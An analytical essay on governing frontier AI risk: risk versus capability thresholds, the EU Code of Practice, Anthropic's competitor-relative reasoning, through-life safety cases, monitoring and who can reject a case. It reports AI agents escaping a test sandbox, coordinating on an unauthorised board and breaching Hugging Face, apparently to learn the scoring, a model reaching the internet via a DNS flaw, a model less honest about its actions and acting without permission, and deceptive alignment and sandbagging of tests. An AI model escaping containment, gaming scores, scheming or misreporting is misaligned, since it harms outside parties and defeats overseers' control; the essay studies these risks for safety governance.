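A *risk threshold* is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as a maximum increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. Most frontier developers instead use *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they must add safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that these are only a proxy for risk and often leave out circumstances such as how many people want to misuse the model.

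The best argument for risk thresholds is that they are stated in terms of harm and are set before the results are known, so a company has less room to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Thresholds in the same units also help the company compare different dangers and avoid spending heavily on preventing cyberattacks while neglecting a greater biological risk. Thresholds also leave the company free to choose its own safety measures and replace them when better ones appear.

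The strongest argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can reliably tell whether a model meets one. A strict threshold also rewards a company for producing a low risk estimate. Other industries offer little help with choosing the level. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Some criteria also become absurd when extended to larger disasters. The Dutch nuclear criterion becomes stricter with the square of the number of deaths, so for a million deaths it would allow a chance of only 1 in a thousand trillion per year.

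It also matters whether a threshold applies to each model or to all models together. If each model may add a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe and ten companies each release four models a year, the total from a year's releases could reach about 1 in 2,500.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds indirectly for now. The developer or regulator sets a risk threshold, works out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and estimates the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. That estimate informs a capability threshold, which the developer can test models against. This seems sensible, though any error in the estimate will carry over into the capability threshold, where it is harder to see.

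A fixed threshold also gives a developer no reason to reduce a risk that is already below it. If the limit were 1 in 100,000 and the developer estimated the risk at 1 in 200,000, it could leave out the £1 million filter, which ALARP would still require. Koessler and colleagues note that many industries combine fixed thresholds with ALARP in bands like HSE's. They also report criticism that ALARP is vague, makes people too averse to risk and stifles innovation.

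### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice

Under the EU Code, developers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them. For each major risk, they normally define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must leave a safety margin for problems such as tests underestimating a model or users getting round safeguards. They may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

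Before putting a model on the market, the developer must also send a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail, and how the developer reached its decision. Developers must keep the report up to date, and the Code also covers reporting serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the underlying rules, including by demanding information or ordering a recall. Developers may comply with the law in some way other than following the Code.

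AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes the best case for this arrangement. The Code requires companies to decide in advance which abilities would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion close to release, and to estimate risks as well as abilities. They must also publish summaries, so outsiders can check some of the reasoning. None of these requirements depends on an exact probability, which nobody has.

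The main objection is that the company still decides what "acceptable" means. OpenAI's framework, for example, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, but sets no maximum probability for such an incident. OpenAI determines whether a model has reached a threshold partly by "holistic judgment", and its tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory. It has been cautious in one respect, by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

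A developer whose model reaches the top tier could also define another tier above it. It would have to justify the change to the AI Office, so the protection depends largely on how hard the AI Office questions the justification. The Code also has no gross-disproportion test. Its requirement to use the state of the art may oblige a company to adopt many cheap measures it has left out, but not a measure that no company has yet adopted.

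### Risk relative to competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect in July 2026, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors that first appeared in version 3.0 in February. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic reasons that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do. If Anthropic slowed down to add safeguards and others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

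Suppose developer A's model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and developer B's adds 3 in 10,000. If A delays its model, B might gain A's customers and cut more corners, raising the risk from B's model to 5 in 10,000, which is more than the original total of 4 in 10,000. A could then argue under ALARP that the delay has no safety benefit, regardless of its cost. But if B also slows down because it faces less pressure, its model might add only 2 in 10,000, and A's delay would halve the total. A has a commercial reason to expect the worse response from B.

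British regulators would be suspicious of this argument, which resembles BP's defence of its relief valves at Texas City. The AI version is stronger, however, because a careful developer that withdraws could leave the same public exposed to a worse model, whereas repairing BP's valves would not have made other refineries more dangerous.

GovAI gives a second reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Weakening the link between thresholds and these consequences may make Anthropic more honest about what it finds, but it also makes it easier for the company to report a high risk and carry on. Outside review offers partial protection. In April, Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial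 stake in the company, to request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers.

The most serious objection is that every company can excuse its own risk by pointing to its competitors'. Koessler and colleagues warn that each developer might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Ziosi and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" problem, in which the total risk rises unnoticed because everyone measures from a moving baseline. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the riskiest one before it, the twentieth could be about six times as risky as the first.

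A fixed baseline keeps dangerous models that competitors release later from making a new model look safer. OpenAI uses one in one of its tiers for biological and chemical weapons, where it measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021.

Comparing a model with others is easier to defend when the harmful capability is already freely available. The EU Code exempts a developer from its security commitments if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Anthropic's argument instead concerns what competitors might do in future. A developer could still put that argument in a safety case by listing the delay as a rejected option, estimating how competitors would respond, and showing how the result changes if the estimate is wrong. If a regulator set the same limit for every developer, B would have to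 wait too, and the argument would apply only to competitors outside the regulator's reach.

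## What an AI safety case covers, who judges it and what it decides

A developer can write a safety case for a release, for a training run or for a model's whole life, and the choice determines which accidents the case could prevent. Most published AI examples cover a release. Researchers from the engineering tradition think this is too narrow, and accidents during testing and training in 2026 strengthened their argument.

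### The dispute over scope

Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases justify a release after development has finished. The developer tests the model, finds no dangerous behaviour and concludes that it is safe to deploy. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that testing how it withstands a bird strike is only one step in the argument for its safety.

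They find the narrower approach in the 2024 framework by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, which ties the case to a "deployment window" and mentions only briefly that developers could adapt it to decisions about further training. They also criticise a 2025 paper from AISI for proposing separate cases, such as one for pretraining, because the stages affect each other. For example, a developer that leaves documents about weapons in the training data must rely more on refusals later.

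Their main argument is that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in safety-critical industries, but that this history doesn't support the researchers' work if they keep the name and leave out the methods. The logic is sound, but nobody has measured how much the full method reduces accidents in those industries, so even when AI researchers follow it, the history gives them only modest support.

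This criticism applies much less to some papers than to others. Buhl and colleagues wrote that developers should explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and defined development to include design, training, fine-tuning and safeguards. AISI's debate sketch also argues from how training shapes a model.

A second reply is that development history is weaker evidence about a neural network than about an engine. An engineer can calculate how much stress a thicker blade will withstand, but a developer that filters its training data can't calculate what the model will still learn. The developer has to make up for this by testing the finished model.

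In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student among York's safety researchers, makes the related argument that applying engineers' safety methods to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems about how intelligent agents work. Engineers begin by drawing a *system boundary* around the things they are responsible for. If they draw it too tightly, they miss risks, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for risks they can't control. They then state the conditions in which the system will operate, usually considering its intended use rather than deliberate attacks.

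Evidence from development may be weak for the reasons given in these replies, but that doesn't justify leaving development out, because a model can do damage during training or testing, before anyone has to decide whether to release it.

### A through-life argument in GSN

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The other is output that could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In simplified form, with labels added, the argument is:

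```
Goal G1: {Frontier AI system} does not lead to {catastrophic
         impact} in {operational context}.
  supported by
    Strategy S1: Argument over identified hazardous events
      in context of
        Context C1: List of hazardous events
                    [confidence argument needed: the list is
                     complete and relevant]
      supported by
        Goal G2: The risk of deceptive alignment is sufficiently
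                 controlled.
          supported by
            Strategy S2: Argument over risk controls through-life
              supported by
                Goal G4: Controls during development are
                         sufficient.
                Goal G5: Controls at deployment are sufficient.
                Goal G6: Controls after deployment are sufficient.
        Goal G3: The capability for hazardous CBRN output is
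                 sufficiently controlled.
                 [same three stages as G2]
```

The evidence for G2 includes training methods meant to make the model's written reasoning more faithful, examinations of its internals for signs that it recognises tests, and monitoring after release. The evidence for G3 includes filtered training data, training to refuse, the hours a red team needs to get past the safeguards, and checks on who may use the model.

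This layout improves on an argument that starts with the finished model, because a reviewer of G3 will ask what the developer did about the training data as well as whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

But every result in the diagram is left blank. For example, one piece of evidence is an "X%" decrease in harmful CBRN output compared with earlier models. Filling in the blanks would not complete the argument, because a percentage decrease doesn't show how much risk remains. A 90% decrease could be a drop from 1,000 harmful answers in 10,000 attempts to 100, or from 10 to 1. The phrase "sufficiently controlled" doesn't give the reviewer a limit to compare either result with.

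The list of hazardous events also ends in "etc". Feakins and colleagues mark where an argument that the list is complete should go, but do not supply one.

The two branches are also linked, because a deceptively aligned model might deliberately do badly in CBRN tests. Part of the evidence for G3 is therefore only as reliable as the argument for G2, which itself depends largely on observing the model. As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which extra training cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Part of that reduction could be due to the model's greater awareness that it was being tested. A through-life structure puts this evidence in context but does not make it more reliable.

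Feakins and colleagues call the example basic and intend to build on it, so these gaps are mostly work still to do.

### Broader cases and live indicators

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues proposed a wider structure in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* in 2025. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded:

- **Balanced:** the case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity, and acknowledges the trade-offs.
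- **Integrated:** the case connects the technical argument to the social and ethical ones in a way that readers can trace.
- **Grounded:** the author keeps to established safety practice, including attention to context and effort in proportion to the risk.

Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model to summarise patients' notes. The developer's argument about weapons would be one part of the safety case. The hospital would also have to consider summaries that omit an allergy, leaks of private records, and worse summaries for some groups of patients. This breadth makes ordinary harms harder to overlook, but it also lengthens the case, and reviewers may spend less time on catastrophic harms.

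A *dynamic safety case* deals with what happens after approval. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Habli developed the idea with an example from aviation. The author connects claims to measurements from the running system, and staff reassess a claim when its measurement passes a limit. For a frontier model, the connections might look like this:

| Claim | Live indicator | What triggers a reassessment |
|---|---|---|
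| Agents in training cannot reach the internet. | Outgoing connections | Any connection |
| Novices cannot get past the safeguards quickly. | Hours a red team needs for each success | Fewer than 40 |
| Monitors catch most sabotage. | Share of planted sabotage caught | Below 95% |

The figures are invented. Inability arguments expire quickly, and this method would help because new results would count against a claim as soon as they arrived. It works only for assumptions that are written down and measurable, and it is too slow when the first sign of failure is the harm itself.

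Since Habli helped write both of these proposals and the Feakins paper, their agreement is not independent support for the through-life approach.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in *sandboxes*, computing environments meant to stop programs from affecting anything outside. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had shared over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

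The safety of a test like this depends on a short argument:

1. The agents may attempt harmful actions, since the test is about hacking.
2. The sandbox keeps those actions from affecting anyone outside.
3. The test is therefore safe whatever the agents do.

The attack showed that the second premise was false. A safety case that began at release would not have covered the attack, because it happened while OpenAI was collecting the kind of evidence such a case would use.

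The sandbox also had too few safeguards to back it up. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

OpenAI then paused two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release and tightened the isolation of its research systems. It also began monitoring all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every step and send anything concerning to automated investigators. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out a problem within 30 minutes.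 OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, the kind of figure an ALARP argument must include.

OpenAI later replayed the July activity through the new monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. That margin is large, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it ran the replay, and recorded agents can't change their tactics in response to a new monitor.

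On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached the internet. Business Today reports that monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Containment had failed again, even after OpenAI had strengthened it, but this time a second safeguard, monitoring, worked. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

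### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Eight days after that escape, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for safety cases about training. The company says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity that makes aviation's rigour hard to match.

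The guidelines have three main headings:

| Heading | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Technical safeguards | Checking training tasks for loopholes, measuring alignment and evaluation awareness, containment, monitoring |
| Operational guidelines | Dissents, approvals, accountability, residual risk, escalation, the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier version |
| Investigations of misalignment incidents | Finding root causes, internal transparency, public disclosure |

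Some of the technical advice addresses problems with AI evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, so that training puts no pressure on it. Developers should also set a level of evaluation awareness that blocks further progress, attack their own sandboxes with partly trained models, and store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them.

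Several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers running the training should be accountable for the safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews.

Three vetoes protect much better against serious flaws if the reviewers think independently. If each reviewer has an even chance of noticing a flaw, three independent reviewers would all miss it one time in eight, while three who relied on the same briefing might all miss it half the time.

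The guidelines pair dissents with *pre-mortems*, exercises in which people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. An employee who doubts a training run can then describe how it might go wrong without accusing a colleague of a mistake.

The documentation should give a complete account of the residual risks. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi worries about enumerating them, which is reasonable because such a list can be as incomplete as a hazard list. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. This would give the developer more data, since attempts should be much more common than successes.

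thezvi thinks that full compliance would be far better than present practice but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A developer could follow every item on such a list and still need an argument that the items together make the risk acceptable. The Tornado case had the same problem.

### From training to release

The Indian Express notes that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They therefore also leave out pretraining, where the CBRN argument of Feakins and colleagues begins. OpenAI's framework for complying with Californian and European law has almost the opposite scope, covering released models and, in some cases, internal deployments where a model might get round oversight.

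OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the research systems or contact agents they should not be able to reach. This is a demanding test if the models try their hardest, but a scheming model could find a way out and not report it.

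By then OpenAI had built what it calls a Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. But giving the order may take much longer. In the September escape, up to 18 minutes passed before anyone began to review the alert, so faster detection and decisions would save more time than stopping the output faster.

The safeguards the argument relies on change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI depends mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it cannot yet rely on a model's alignment. Once employees use the model for real work, it may have access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code, so alignment and real-time controls become more important. Because the case depends most on alignment when the model has the most access, the evidence for alignment must be strong before the first internal deployment. Tests that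 the model can recognise as tests are poor evidence of alignment.

This is closer to the through-life approach than a single check before release would be. To follow that approach fully, OpenAI would need to carry claims forward from one review to the next, so that when a problem was discovered in use, it also re-examined the argument about training.

Google DeepMind instead ties its reviews to a model's capabilities. In September 2025 it said that it reviews a safety case before an external launch if the model has reached one of the company's critical capability levels, and that it was extending this to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes Google DeepMind's rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve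 the response plan.

DeepMind's approach saves effort on weak models, but it depends on noticing in time that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI's September guidelines would require documentation for every frontier reinforcement learning run, regardless of the capability test results. The July incident supports OpenAI's approach because the accident happened during a capability test.

### Who can reject a safety case

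Britain's offshore regulator can keep an installation shut by rejecting its safety case, but the people who judge AI safety cases mostly work for the developer. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about risk, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions.

Internal review can stop a release, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. According to press reports quoted by thezvi, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The company therefore had both commercial and safety reasons to hold it back. A better test of internal review would be a model that customers wanted but whose safety case was incomplete.

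David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its models, has since left the company and called its culture "broken". Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports his view that OpenAI takes too little care as it moves from one launch to the next. This is one former employee's judgement, but he had direct experience of preparing such reports.

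Outside evaluators are more independent but have less power. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct parts of its sabotage risk report, but METR could not have stopped the model's release. An evaluator also depends on the developer for access, and may hesitate to write a review that would keep it from being invited back.

Two Californian bills could give outside assessment a firmer legal basis. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, announced the company's support for both in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, after the legislature had passed them and sent them to the governor. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would create rules on the registration, independence and accountability of AI auditors. Lehane does not mention any power for an assessor or auditor to block a release. Without one,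 a critical audit would work mainly through publicity, lawsuits and pressure from customers.

OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent assessments nationally. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for this, points out that the plan assumes a new industry of private assessors. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, the government might do the work faster and more independently. The commentary also says that liability for severe harm is the part that would give the other duties consequences, but that the blueprint states it only as a principle.

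Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also intend to form their own body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. It could help establish the good practice that the field lacks, and shared rules would reduce each company's fear of falling behind by being careful. But because the body would judge its own founders, its standard could settle at the level all three already meet, unless outsiders had a say in setting it.

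The European Commission's power to order a recall is the closest thing to a regulator's veto, but a recall comes after release, so it would not have prevented the accident that affected Hugging Face. To prevent such an accident, a government would need authority over training and testing, and staff who could understand a sandbox argument well enough to reject it.

### Whether writing a case distorts judgement

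Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that safety cases make people worse at judging the evidence. Researchers who write one have to argue that the model is safe, and may come to believe it because they have argued for it. Nancy Leveson made much the same objection to industrial safety cases.

Greenblatt also doubts that AI companies will be able to write strong safety cases for very capable models within a few years, or that they would stop on their own if they couldn't. Safety cases would then bias a company's reasoning without halting the project. He would rather have developers publish risk reports, which don't have to conclude that the model is safe.

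Feakins and colleagues reply that this is a criticism of AI safety cases as people currently write them. In established practice, the author collects evidence about risks throughout development, when there is no finished product to defend. That should help, because an engineer who finds a problem early can still fix it easily. The reply is only a partial answer, because the author still has to argue for safety in the end and Leveson was objecting to the established practice.

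Joshua Clymer, who led two of the AI papers, reports the opposite of what Greenblatt predicts. He says that working on safety cases has made him think more clearly, and he expects most of their value to come from this. For example, the work drew his attention to failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen in use. But a risk report could bring the same benefit if the people writing it thought as carefully about what the tests might miss.

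A better defence of the safety case is that it can fail. Anthropic's risk reports set no limit beforehand, so no finding would automatically have counted as unacceptable. If a developer sets a limit first and gives somebody the authority to enforce it, an inadequate safety case stops the project. Where nobody has that authority, Greenblatt seems right to prefer risk reports, because a safety case would only justify a decision the company had already made.

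Developers could also have one team write a risk report and take no part in the decision. Managers who wanted to proceed would then have to explain why the reported risk was acceptable. Greenblatt's objection would still apply to the managers' argument, but the people with a veto could check it against evidence that the managers had not selected.
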